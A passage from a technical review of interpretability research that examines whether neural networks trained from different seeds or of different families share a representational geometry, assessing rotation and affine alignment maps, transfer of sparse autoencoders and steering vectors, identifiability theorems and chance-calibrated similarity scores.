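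The firing correlation is the better test because shuffling would destroy it. Rotation clearly helps here, since the raw correlations on Pythia are close to zero. But at the best site the average correlation after rotation is 0.44, and a feature with that correlation has only about 19% of the variation in its activity in one network predictable from the other. When McCann ran the toy autoencoder on its own network, the correlation was 0.96 to 1.00. Judged by these correlations, the residual after rotation is large, though McCann concludes that it is small and that rotation accounts for most of the difference between seeds.

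Some of the residual may come from poorly trained autoencoders. McCann trained and evaluated the Pythia autoencoders on 65,536 tokens, or 16 per dictionary direction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 500 million in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Poorly trained directions may respond to noise, which won't correlate across networks. Some of the residual may also be real, because networks trained from different seeds don't compute quite the same function. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence* found measurable differences between the outputs of Pythia seeds at 410 million parameters, though two of those seeds were outliers whose loss had spiked during training.

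Agreement is somewhat higher in other model families. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a single dictionary trained on four language models, after learned adapters mapped their activations into a common space. For the same input, two models shared about 24 of their 32 most active features. The dictionary was trained on all four models, or all but one of each pair, so the comparison is biased in its favor.

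*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reports a test that, like the firing correlation, depends on matching inputs. After a single rotation between separately trained English and French models, the correct counterpart ranked first in 98.1% of cases at the best layer. The remaining mismatch was spread over many directions, mostly outside the target's principal ones. That would reconcile the two kinds of result, because a rotation can align the large directions well enough to identify an input while leaving the small directions, on which many sparse features depend, misaligned.

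### Why do the dictionaries match at 0.91?

One of McCann's results seems to contradict the rest. McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each Pythia seed and, for each direction in one seed's dictionary, looked for the closest match in another's, using raw coordinates without rotation. The average cosine was 0.91 to 0.93, and at intermediate layers at least 99% of directions had a match with a cosine above 0.5.

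This should not happen if networks with different seeds differ by a random rotation, because the best of 4,096 random candidates in 512 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.16. Rotating the activations also rotates the decoder's directions, which conflicts with McCann's explanation that the decoders agree while the encoder reads from a rotated frame.

A more likely explanation is that the autoencoders started from the same random values and never moved far from them. If two dictionary directions start out identical, and each drifts in an unrelated way until its cosine with the starting value is 0.954, their cosine with each other will be 0.954², or 0.91. The match would then reflect the autoencoders' shared starting point, not the language models.

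Korznikov and colleagues show that a dictionary can stay this close to its start and still explain most of the variance. They trained an autoencoder on Gemma 2, a language model with two billion parameters, and forced every decoder direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with its random starting value. The autoencoder explained 69% of the variance, compared with 85% for an unconstrained one. In an ordinary run, explained variance reached 80% after 5% of the training steps, when most directions had hardly turned, and ended at 86%.

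Dictionaries with different starting values come to agree much more slowly, even on the same network. According to *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, reconstruction in a small arithmetic transformer levelled off by epoch 20, while the match between dictionaries kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and ended at 0.73. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained large dictionaries on one layer of Llama 3 8B from different seeds and found only 30% of features in both. The criteria differ, and autoencoders of McCann's type tend to be more stable, but dictionaries from different networks are unlikely to agree far better than dictionaries from the same one. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the subspaces spanned by groups of features recur across seeds, even where the individual directions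 don't.

*Aligned Training* (2026) reports that another method appeared stable across seeds only because of shared initialisation.

McCann doesn't state how the autoencoders were initialised, so the explanation remains a conjecture. The code is public, so anyone could easily test it by retraining the autoencoders from different seeds and checking whether the match falls from 0.91 towards 0.16.

A result from another pair of models, trained independently from scratch, fits the conjecture. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) describes a crosscoder, an autoencoder that learns one list of features for two models but a separate decoder for each. The crosscoder classed 18,940 features as shared, but for most of the ordinary shared features, the cosine between the two models' decoder directions was near zero. We would expect this if the models used unrelated coordinate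 systems, although the paper interprets it as a sign that the crosscoder overestimates how much the models share.

McCann's warning about comparing decoder directions therefore holds, perhaps more strongly than intended, since the score may not reflect the networks at all. But the warning doesn't discredit all the research on shared features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) matched features by how their activity correlates, then compared the feature spaces with measures that ignore rotation.

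### Steering vectors from another seed

McCann also built steering vectors on one seed and added them to others without rotating them. In the toy networks with shared input and output weights, the result depended on the vector. One that shifted the predicted bracket depth worked almost equally well everywhere, with an effect 1.02 times as large in the other seeds at the highest agreement. The frozen output weights read depth along the same direction in every network, keeping that direction fixed. A vector that suppressed the "invalid" signal needed about four times the strength in the other seeds. A third, for closing brackets, had no effect in its own network at half strength but cut accuracy by 18 percentage points in the others.

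Pythia networks trained from different seeds share no weights. McCann tested three vectors at layer 3, each built from 20 sentences per class, for sentiment, bias towards certain names and the size of numbers. At every strength, each vector changed the other networks' output probabilities 1.8 to 10 times as much as it changed those of the network it came from.

McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but the measurements don't show a reversal. The ratios compare Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how much a probability distribution has changed and are never negative, so they can't distinguish a reversed effect from an unrelated one. A random rotation also gives no reason to expect a reversal, because the small cosine between the original vector and its proper counterpart is as likely to be positive as negative. The transferred vector should act like a random vector of the same length,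 but McCann doesn't report a comparison that would test this.

The paper's abstract states that a fitted rotation transfers steering vectors as well as dictionaries. McCann did not test this. A post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, lists improvement after rotation among the predictions that could prove the account wrong.

Evidence from different model families suggests the prediction is right. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) covers 17 language models and rotates vectors for single words from one model family into another. The vectors come from the models' derivatives instead of their raw activations, so this isn't quite McCann's procedure. In the middle layers, the intended word came first among 2,500 candidates in 95.5% of tests, compared with 98.2% for the receiving model's own vectors. A rotation that works this well across families probably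 works between seeds too.

### Aligning the weights

If two toy networks were the same network in different coordinates, some combination of known symmetries would turn one's weights into the other's. McCann searched for such a combination among reorderings of heads and neurons, rescalings of neurons, and rotations of the stream and of the spaces inside the heads. Before the analysis, McCann set the largest acceptable mismatch in any weight matrix at a mean squared difference of 0.001. The smallest mismatch found between networks with shared input and output weights was 0.26 to 0.30. For networks that shared nothing, it was 6.8 to 8.6, mostly because of their output weights.

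McCann then tried to reduce the mismatch in weights and activations together, found that both got worse, and concluded that the best rotations for the two lie in separate regions that no compromise can connect. This experiment is unconvincing. The printed objective is

(1 − λ) × weight mismatch + λ × activation mismatch

with λ set to 0, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. At 10 and 100, the first factor is negative, so the objective rewards a larger weight mismatch. At λ = 1, only the activations count, and their mismatch should then be at its lowest. McCann nevertheless reports a higher activation mismatch than at λ = 0, where the objective ignores activations entirely. The optimiser must have failed to find the minimum, so the result says little about whether a better alignment exists.

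Another test gives better evidence that the networks work differently inside. McCann replaced the output of each of ten components with its average and measured how much the loss rose. These increases correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 between one toy network and its aligned siblings. Yet the networks behaved almost identically, with output differences below McCann's strict threshold in three pairs out of four. Two networks can therefore produce nearly the same outputs, and have activations with largely the same shape, while relying on their components to different degrees.

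### Drift within one training run

A network's coordinates also change as it trains. In the toy model, the change between steps 30,000 and 58,000 was modest. An autoencoder from one checkpoint explained 0.90 to 0.95 of the variance at the other without correction, and 0.98 to 0.999 after a rotation. At the late sites, the fitted rotation was a distance of about 3.0 from the identity, equivalent to an average cosine of 0.93 between each axis and its rotated version.

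McCann compared layer 3 of a single Pythia run at step 3,000 and at the final step, 143,000. The autoencoder scored 0.907 on the checkpoint it came from and −0.86 on the other. A rotation raised the second score to 0.73, well short of full recovery. The rotation's distance from the identity was 16.81.

In 512 dimensions, practically every rotation is about 32 from the identity, so the part of the orthogonal group within 16.81 is vanishingly small. McCann describes it as about half of the group because 16.81 is roughly half of 32, but that is a ratio of distances, not volumes. The trace is easier to interpret. It gives an average cosine of 0.72, so the network kept much of its coordinate system through 98% of its training run. This makes it a little surprising that the raw transfer failed so badly. The leading directions may have turned more than the average one, or the scale and mean of the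 activations may have changed, and a rotation can't correct a change of scale.

All of this rests on one layer, one seed and one pair of checkpoints, and McCann's post calls it the most dubious part of the work. Further training of an already trained model seems to change the coordinates less. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that steering vectors for mathematical reasoning mostly kept some of their benefit when moved, without any rotation, between base, instruction-tuned and mathematics-trained versions of the same model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes can still work after further training rotates the coordinates.

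## Is a rotation enough between different models?

Networks that differ in training data, size or architecture are less likely to share a geometry than networks that differ only in their random seed. A rotation can still capture much of the mapping between related models. Among vision transformers, for example, fitted rotations can transfer about half of the gain from fine-tuning (further training on a particular task). Whether that is enough depends on whether the mapping must preserve the template's distances or only the information that a linear readout can recover.

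### Fitting the map

Let X and Y be two networks' mean-centered activations for the same inputs in the same order. To fit an alignment map, a researcher chooses a family of maps and finds the member that brings X closest to Y.

For rotations and reflections, the solution is the matrix R = UVᵀ from the Procrustes distance, where XᵀY = USVᵀ. A rotation doesn't change the size of X, so

‖XR − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(RᵀXᵀY)

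and the best R is the one with the largest trace. Substituting USVᵀ turns the trace into tr(ZS), where Z = VᵀRᵀU is also a rotation or reflection. No entry of such a matrix exceeds 1, so the trace is at most the sum of the singular values. It reaches that sum when Z = I, which means R = UVᵀ.

Ordinary least squares fits an affine map with the matrix A = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY and the shift that makes the means agree once A is applied. At width 768, an affine map has 590,592 free parameters, compared with 294,528 for a rotation.

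Both methods need paired inputs, because row 12 of X has to come from the same input as row 12 of Y. For language models, this means running both models on the same text and matching their tokens. Models with different tokenisers split a sentence in different places, so researchers either choose models that share a tokeniser or average the activations over each sentence.

Researchers also need to test the map on inputs that were not used to fit it. With 769 inputs or fewer, an affine map at width 768 can generally fit any target perfectly. A rotation is less flexible, but it overfits too. If two networks each assigned independent random 768-dimensional vectors to 100 inputs, the best rotation would give an average cosine of about 0.97 between the two vectors for each input. On new inputs, the average would be about zero.

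### A shared shape in different coordinates

*Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (Son, Jung et al., 2026) compares two vision transformers, which are models that treat image patches as tokens. The two have the same design and width, but one was trained on DataComp-XL and the other on LAION-2B, both large collections of captioned images. The inputs to corresponding layers had high CKA but very low cosine similarity in raw coordinates. A Procrustes map fitted on 100 images raised the cosine similarity substantially.

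CKA stayed high because rotation does not change it. The rise in cosine is more informative, because 100 images of this kind give nearly 20,000 patch vectors. If these were all independent, a rotation fitted to two unrelated networks would reach a cosine of only about 0.17. But the fitting formula does not subtract the means, so part of the rise may come from aligning the two average activations.

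### Moving a fine-tuning update

Son and colleagues wanted to move a task vector, the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning. Adding it to another model would ideally give that model the same skill without any training. Such an update needs two maps, because a weight matrix connects two spaces. If a layer computes y = xW, a step of gradient descent changes W by −η xᵀg, where η is the step size and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output y. The whole update is a sum of such products:

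τ = −Σ η xᵀg

If R_in changes the coordinates of the inputs and R_out changes those of the output gradients, the update τ becomes R_inᵀ τ R_out. The BiCo method fits R_in to the two models' input activations and R_out to their output gradients. It needs only one forward and one backward pass through each model.

The tests covered eight image classification tasks, including satellite images, traffic signs and handwritten digits. For the two models of equal width, the target's average accuracy was 62.2% before any transfer. Adding the update without alignment lowered it to 54.2%. With 100 images to fit the maps, aligning only the inputs gave 61.2%, aligning only the outputs gave 70.5%, and aligning both gave 79.7%. Fine-tuning the target directly gave 92.9%.

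An earlier method called THESEUS, which fits both maps to activations, reached 69.0%. This gap of more than 10 points would be hard to explain if the two models were exact rotated copies, because an output's activations and gradients would turn by the same rotation and either could be used to find it. In practice, activations give most weight to directions that vary a lot, while gradients give most weight to directions that affect the loss. The relation between the models is therefore probably only roughly a rotation, or the data determine different parts of it in the two fits. BiCo also uses the labels of its 100 images to compute the loss, which gives it information about the task that activations alone don't contain.

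The table shows how much of the fine-tuning gain BiCo recovered with 100 images. B/16, B/16-plus and L/14 are vision transformers, listed from smallest to largest. L/14 is also deeper than the other two, so the researchers matched its layers to the smaller model's by relative depth.

| Source and target | Target before transfer | After transfer | Target fine-tuned directly | Share of the gain recovered |
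|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 to B/16, different data | 62.2% | 79.7% | 92.9% | 57% |
| B/16 to B/16-plus | 57.7% | 76.5% | 92.9% | 54% |
| B/16-plus to B/16 | 62.2% | 81.4% | 92.9% | 63% |
| B/16 to L/14 | 73.0% | 83.2% | 94.7% | 47% |
| L/14 to B/16 | 65.7% | 79.9% | 93.6% | 51% |

The paper gives 70.3% as the starting accuracy of L/14, but its own figures for the eight tasks average 73.0%, so L/14 gains about 10 points instead of 13.

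The averages combine very different results across tasks. When the update moved from B/16-plus to B/16, accuracy on handwritten digits rose from 65.8% to 93.2%. On a set of 397 kinds of scene it rose only from 70.4% to 71.2%, whereas direct fine-tuning reached 79.4%. Accuracy also depended on the images used to fit the maps. For the transfer from B/16 to B/16-plus, 100 images from a single class gave 66.0% instead of 76.5%. With only ten images to fit the maps from B/16-plus to B/16, accuracy on satellite images fell from 50.2% to 20.4%.

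Some of the remaining error may arise because BiCo fits rotations everywhere, including inside the MLPs, where the weights generally can't absorb them. BiCo's results also come from closely related models, and Son and colleagues expect very different architectures to need more general maps.

### Affine maps between language models of different sizes

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted affine maps between a smaller and a larger model from each of the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. For each pair, they trained one map from the smaller model's residual stream to the larger model's, and another in the reverse direction. The training objective penalised each map's error and the error after a round trip, so that each map would nearly undo the other. They trained on activations from 180,000 samples of web text and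 held out another 1,000 samples for testing.

They first tested the maps by starting a text in one model and finishing it in the other. When GPT-2 small computed the early layers and GPT-2 medium the later ones, the prediction loss was 3.08, no better than the small model alone (3.07) and worse than the medium one (2.77). Passing from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to the 9-billion-parameter one did more damage, giving a loss of 3.28, compared with 2.52 and 2.36 for the two models alone.

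The maps can also carry a sparse autoencoder from the smaller model to the larger. The larger model's activation goes down into the smaller model's coordinates, through the old dictionary, and back up. Since both maps are affine, these steps combine into a single autoencoder of the usual form. It works much less well than the original did in its own model:

| Pair | Variance explained in the smaller model | Variance explained in the larger model after transfer |
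|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M to 160M | 83% | 48% |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 89% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 2B to 9B | 79% | 58% |

Part of this loss is unavoidable. GPT-2 small has 768 coordinates and GPT-2 medium has 1,024, so the transferred dictionary misses at least 256 of the larger model's dimensions. A transferred dictionary is still a useful starting point for training. In Pythia, an autoencoder that started from one needed 30% to 50% less compute than one trained from scratch to explain about 90% of the variance.

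Steering vectors show more clearly where the maps fail. Chen and colleagues built vectors that make Gemma answer English prompts in another language, then moved them from the 9B model to the 2B model. The table gives the share of 163 prompts that the 2B model answered in the intended language, for five of the 20 languages tested.

| Language | Vector built on the 2B model | Vector mapped from the 9B model |
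|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% |
| French | 83% | 77% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% |
| Latvian | 50% | 0% |

Transfer worked better for languages that were more common in web text of the kind used to fit the maps. Like the similarity scores, a least-squares fit gives little weight to a direction that rarely varies, so it can get that direction badly wrong with almost no increase in total error. When vectors were mapped from 2B to 9B instead, the common languages again transferred best, but the comparison is less clear because the 9B model's own vectors often failed. Its own French vector worked on 9% of prompts, while the one mapped from 2B worked on 69%.

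Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect the special tokens that mark turns in a chat, because these vectors depend on activations at the end of a chat prompt and the maps' training data contained no such tokens. If they are right, an alignment map needs to be fitted on the kinds of input where it will be used, even if it does well on held-out text of another kind.

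These results don't show that an affine map is necessary. Chen and colleagues don't report fitting a rotation to the same activations, and rotations alone have mapped single-word vectors from one language model family to another.

### Across model families

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) tested models from four developers: Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and FLAN-T5-base. The first three process text from left to right, while FLAN-T5's encoder processes it in both directions. The alignment map was a small neural network, which can bend the space as well as stretch it.

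The test used 20 held-out questions. The map succeeded on a question if the mapped activation was closer to the target model's activation for that question than to its activations for the other 19, so guessing would succeed 5% of the time. The map succeeded on 45% to 50% of questions for the three pairs of left-to-right models, but on only 5% from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5. With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval for a score of 45% runs from 25% to 65%.

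In a harder test, Cárdenas Piepereit checked whether the target model could use the mapped activation. He gave the target a neutral prompt, replaced one activation in a middle layer with the mapped one, and let the model write 25 tokens. A trial succeeded if the representation of the generated text was closest to that of the original question. From Qwen2 to Phi-3, 7 of 30 trials (23.3%) succeeded, compared with none when the activation came from a different question. No trials succeeded for either pair with Mistral as the target, although the map had found the right activation just as often.

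Even in the successful trials, the text was only loosely related to the question. An activation for a question about the square of 9 led to text about the area of a triangle, and one about the wheels of a bicycle led to text about animals' legs. The statistical evidence is also weak. The corrected p-value is 0.047, and its calculation assumes that the 30 trials are independent, although they are ten questions with three random seeds each. The study did not test inserting Mistral's own activation for a question, so the failure on Mistral could be due to the insertion method rather than the map.

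A small sample may also have inflated some of the study's similarity scores. In the middle layers, CKA between Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 was about 0.01, compared with 0.81 to 0.82 between untrained, randomly initialised versions of the same models. Procrustes similarity was 0.11 to 0.12 for the trained models and 0.95 for the untrained ones. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this reversal to a few very large activations in the trained models. That could explain the low scores, but the high ones may simply come from having too few inputs. If the comparison used only the study's 24 pairs of words, it had at most 48 inputs for layers with 768 and 896 coordinates. Unrelated random vectors would then give a CKA of about 0.94 and a Procrustes similarity of about 0.98. Mutual nearest-neighbour alignment avoided the problem, giving 0.18 to 0.30 for the trained models and 0.05 to 0.06 for the untrained ones.

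### Does theory predict a rotation?

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that, under certain conditions, two models with identical outputs have last-layer representations that differ only by an invertible linear map. The theorem covers any model that gives label y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where f(x) is the last representation of the input and g(y) is a vector for the label. Most language models have this form, with the next token as the label. The proof is short:

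1. Suppose a second model, with f′ and g′, gives every label the same probability on every input. The ratio between the probabilities of any two labels a and b is then also the same. Taking logarithms gives f′(x)·(g′(a) − g′(b)) = f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)).
2. Let M be the width of the representation. Choose M pairs of labels and put the differences between their vectors into the columns of two square matrices, D′ for the second model and D for the first. Then f′(x)D′ = f(x)D for every input.
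3. If D and D′ are invertible, f′(x) = f(x)A, where A = DD′⁻¹ is the same matrix for every input.

The condition in the last step requires that there be more labels than coordinates and that the label vectors differ in every direction. Language models usually meet it because they have tens of thousands of tokens and only a few thousand coordinates.

The proof doesn't require A to be a rotation, because the label vectors can compensate for any stretch of f. But RMSNorm can rule out a stretch. If f(x) and f′(x) both come directly from an RMSNorm without gains, all their vectors have the same length. A linear map that preserves this length must be a rotation or reflection, as long as the activations vary enough to constrain the map in every direction. With gains, the same holds after dividing them out. The last layer of many current language models is therefore a more favourable case than the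 general theorem suggests.

The theorem doesn't cover earlier layers, where researchers usually want to place a template. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, and the models' last layers were much more linearly related to each other than three earlier layers were. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) prove a result for earlier layers. Suppose two networks have the same outputs, and the part of each network after the chosen layer changes small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. Then the two layers agree up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most a constant times √(2L + L²).

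If L is zero, the error is zero. But the square root makes the bound grow quickly, to 0.14 times the constant at L = 0.01 and 0.46 times at L = 0.1. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test. Language models seem unlikely to meet it closely, because many different texts lead to nearly the same next-token prediction, so the later layers must bring distant activations close together.

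All these theorems also assume identical outputs, which separately trained models never have. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that two models can have nearly identical outputs even though no linear map can align their representations. They construct two models whose label vectors use the same set of directions but assign the labels to them differently. Each input's representation moves with its correct label. As the label vectors get longer, both models become so confident in the correct label that it hardly matters which other labels lie nearby. When the length rose from 3 to 18, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between the representations never exceeded 0.001.

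Something similar can happen in training. The same paper describes two image classifiers with two-dimensional representations and nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18. One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. The canonical correlation between their representations was 0.55. The pair shows that equally good models can have different representations, but the divergence between their outputs was about 1.1, so it doesn't show this for models with nearly identical outputs. Two dimensions also leave very little room to put every class near all the classes it resembles.

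*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) shows that if two models' logits (the scores before they become probabilities) are close enough, their last layers must be close to linearly related. This is a stricter condition than a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, which implies close logits only if no label's probability ever falls below some minimum τ. The squared distance between the logits is then at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With 50,000 tokens as the labels, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million. For the bound to guarantee a squared distance below 1, the divergence would have to be less than about 0.00000004.

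This matters for distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. Students usually learn by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but in experiments by Nielsen and colleagues, students that matched the teacher's logits instead preserved more of the concepts that a linear readout could find in the teacher. A template from the teacher may therefore not fit a student, even if the two make the same predictions.

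### What survives of the template

A rotation preserves all of the template's distances and angles, but an affine map generally preserves only what a linear readout can recover. The singular values of the affine map's matrix A show how much it distorts distances and angles. If the largest is twice the smallest, two perpendicular directions can end up only 53 degrees apart. At a ratio of 1.1, the angle stays above 84 degrees. A researcher who has fitted an affine map can therefore use the singular values to check whether the map is close to a rotation with scaling.

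Least squares shrinks noisy directions, so a fitted map can be stretched even when the networks' shared geometry differs only by a rotation. Suppose two networks contain the same two features, related by a rotation, with variances of 100 and 1. If each network also has independent noise with a variance of 1 in every direction, the least-squares affine map multiplies the larger feature by about 0.99 and the smaller one by 0.5. Mapping a template this way would flatten it along the weaker feature. A rotation preserves distances, so it is the safer choice when the template's distances matter, even if its prediction error is higher.

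Fitting both kinds of map to the same activations and comparing their errors on held-out inputs would show how much the extra flexibility helps. Son and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Cárdenas Piepereit each used a different kind of map on different models, so their results can't provide this comparison.

Unequal widths add a further difficulty. The table describes maps that fit the data without error.

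| Map | What it keeps of the template |
|---|---|
| Rotation into a wider network | All distances and angles, but the extra dimensions stay undetermined |
| Affine map into a wider network, full rank | Straight lines, parallels and linear readouts, with the extra dimensions undetermined |
| Linear map into a narrower network | Only what lies in the dimensions that the map keeps |
| Nonlinear map | Nothing guaranteed |

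Son and colleagues map a narrow network to a wide one using a matrix R with RRᵀ = I, which places the whole template in the wider space without distorting it. A template from GPT-2 small occupies at most 768 of GPT-2 medium's 1,024 dimensions and contains no information about the rest. Forcing the activations to be zero in the remaining dimensions would stop the larger model from using them for the template's inputs.

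Mapping to a narrower model can lose information, because no linear map can keep 1,024 independent dimensions in a space of 768. Projecting onto fewer dimensions can shorten distances but not lengthen them, and two inputs that differ only along a lost direction end up at the same point. UVᵀ still gives the greatest overlap with Y, but not necessarily the smallest error, because the size of XR now depends on which directions R keeps. BiCo nevertheless recovered its largest share of the fine-tuning gain when moving to a narrower model, presumably because the updates depended mainly on directions that the maps kept. A small template can be mapped without any loss. For example, the seven days of the week span at most six dimensions after centring, so a suitable map can fit them exactly into any layer with at least six dimensions.

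If two models share a vocabulary, a map between them can be built without paired activations. *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for Llama 2 models. One model's output matrix turns its last activation into a score for each token, and the pseudoinverse of the other model's output matrix turns those scores into an activation for that model. This works for any pair of widths, and the resulting map is close to the one that Roeder and colleagues derive for models with identical outputs. But the output matrices can stretch some directions more than others, so the map doesn't generally preserve a template's distances. Using the map in earlier layers also requires assuming that the output matrix applies to activations there, though it was trained only on last-layer activations.

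## Do networks converge on a geometry precise enough to fix?

Fitted maps between different models recover only part of what a researcher might want to reuse, but the gap could shrink by itself as models improve. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) hypothesise that it will, because networks trained with different objectives, on different data and in different modalities (kinds of data, such as images and text) are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name alludes to Plato's cave, with images and sentences as shadows of one world. Networks that model the shadows well enough should end up representing the same thing.

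Their main argument is that every additional task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a model that has to do many things well. Larger networks are also more likely to reach the best of those that remain. If this is right, researchers could take a template from any sufficiently capable model, and the representations of other capable models would already nearly match it.

### The evidence from shared neighbours

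Huh and colleagues tested the idea mainly with mutual nearest-neighbour alignment. They compared 78 vision models on photographs of places and found that models that did well on a range of visual tasks shared more neighbours with one another than weaker models did.

To compare modalities, the researchers used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. They ran the images through a vision model and the captions through a language model, then compared each item's ten nearest neighbours in the two models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models, even though the language models had learned from text alone.

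The overlap is modest. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement with the vision model DINOv2 and a three-billion-parameter language model and got a score of 0.135, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. The result also depends on the measure. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) quotes Huh and colleagues as finding only "a very weak trend" with CKA, even among models of the same modality.

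### What unrelated networks would score

A score of 0.135 means little unless we know what score two unrelated networks would get. One way to find out is to shuffle the pairs so that each image goes with a random caption. This keeps the shape of both clouds of points but removes any real correspondence between them.

After shuffling, the average neighbour-overlap score is k/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs, because each of an input's k neighbours in one model has that chance of being among its k neighbours in the other. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, the average is 0.0098, however wide the layers are.

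Linear CKA is different. Let K and L be the centred tables of dot products. Averaged over all shuffles, every diagonal entry of L becomes tr(L)/n, where the trace tr(L) is the sum of the diagonal. Every other entry becomes −tr(L)/(n(n − 1)), because the rows of a centred table sum to zero. Multiplying this average table by K, entry by entry, and adding up gives tr(K)tr(L)/(n − 1). Dividing by ‖K‖‖L‖ then gives

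average CKA after shuffling = √(PR(K) × PR(L)) / (n − 1)

where PR is the participation ratio, the effective number of dimensions. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, use this formula to predict chance levels from each model's features separately. Two layers with a participation ratio of 25 would score 0.024 by chance on 1,024 inputs. Two layers of unrelated random vectors would score about 0.50 at width 1,024 and 0.80 at width 4,096. Larger models tend to have wider layers, so their CKA scores can rise without any increase in real similarity.

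Depth adds to the problem because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so the highest score that arises by chance tends to be higher.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for both effects. They shuffle the inputs many times, using the same shuffle for all layers, and record the highest score each time. From these they take a threshold c that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

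(s − c)/(1 − c), or zero if s is below c

so a perfect match still scores 1. A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5, and 0.56 if it is 0.1. On artificial data with no relation between the two sides, raw scores rose with width and depth while calibrated scores stayed at zero.

### Does the trend survive calibration?

Gröger and colleagues repeated the image–caption comparison with 12 language models and 17 vision models (204 pairs). For each measure, they correlated the score with the language models' ranking by capability. Calibration reduced this correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. A version of CKA that responds only to very close inputs showed no alignment after calibration, which suggests that the models match in which inputs are neighbours but not in how far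 apart those inputs are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

These correlations show whether similarity rises with capability, but a template depends on how similar the models are to each other, which the correlations don't measure. A measure could have a correlation of 0.85 even if the most similar pair of models shared few neighbours.

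Shi and colleagues also show that calibration can remove a real trend in CKA. The threshold depends on the layers with the highest chance level, which need not be the layers that match best. For example, if a larger model raises the best CKA from 0.50 to 0.55 while the highest chance level at any layer rises from 0.20 to 0.35, the calibrated score falls from 0.375 to 0.31. But if the best-matching layers had a chance level of 0.10 in both models, the score calibrated at those layers would rise from 0.44 to 0.50.

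They tested this on four families of language models. The table gives the average rank correlation between language-model size and CKA, using the highest CKA score over all pairs of layers.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The raw score grew faster than the chance level only in Pythia, and the trend survived only there. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, either in the middle or at the end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. A version of CKA with a chance level of zero also kept its trend. The calibrated maximum is still a sound test of whether two networks share anything, but a poor guide to whether they share more as they grow. Whether global geometry converges is therefore an open question.

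The evidence for convergence is also fragile. The data include only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for a significant trend. The trends also depend on preprocessing. Huh and colleagues clip extreme values before scaling each vector to unit length. After subtracting the chance level, the BLOOMZ trends at mid depth were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap with clipping, and −1.00 and −0.92 without it. A few extreme values can evidently determine whether larger models look more or less alike, even on the measure that survives calibration. A template recorded from raw activations would include those values.

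### The same neighbours at different distances

Unlike neighbour overlap, CKA includes distant pairs of inputs and depends on exact similarities. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, separate these two differences on the same 204 pairs of models. They keep the neighbours that both models share and give each one a weight that depends on how well its distances agree. They first divide each model's distances by the 90th percentile, which removes differences of overall scale. If r is the ratio of the longer distance to the shorter, the weight is

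w = r^(−1/τ)

where a smaller τ makes the test stricter. With τ = 1, a neighbour that is twice as far away in one model as in the other still counts half. With τ = 0.01, a difference of 0.7% is enough to halve its weight.

| τ | Mismatch that halves a neighbour's weight | Weight at a 10% mismatch | Alignment kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.91 | 85.6% |
| 0.1 | 7.2% | 0.39 | 39.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 0.00007 | 5.8% |

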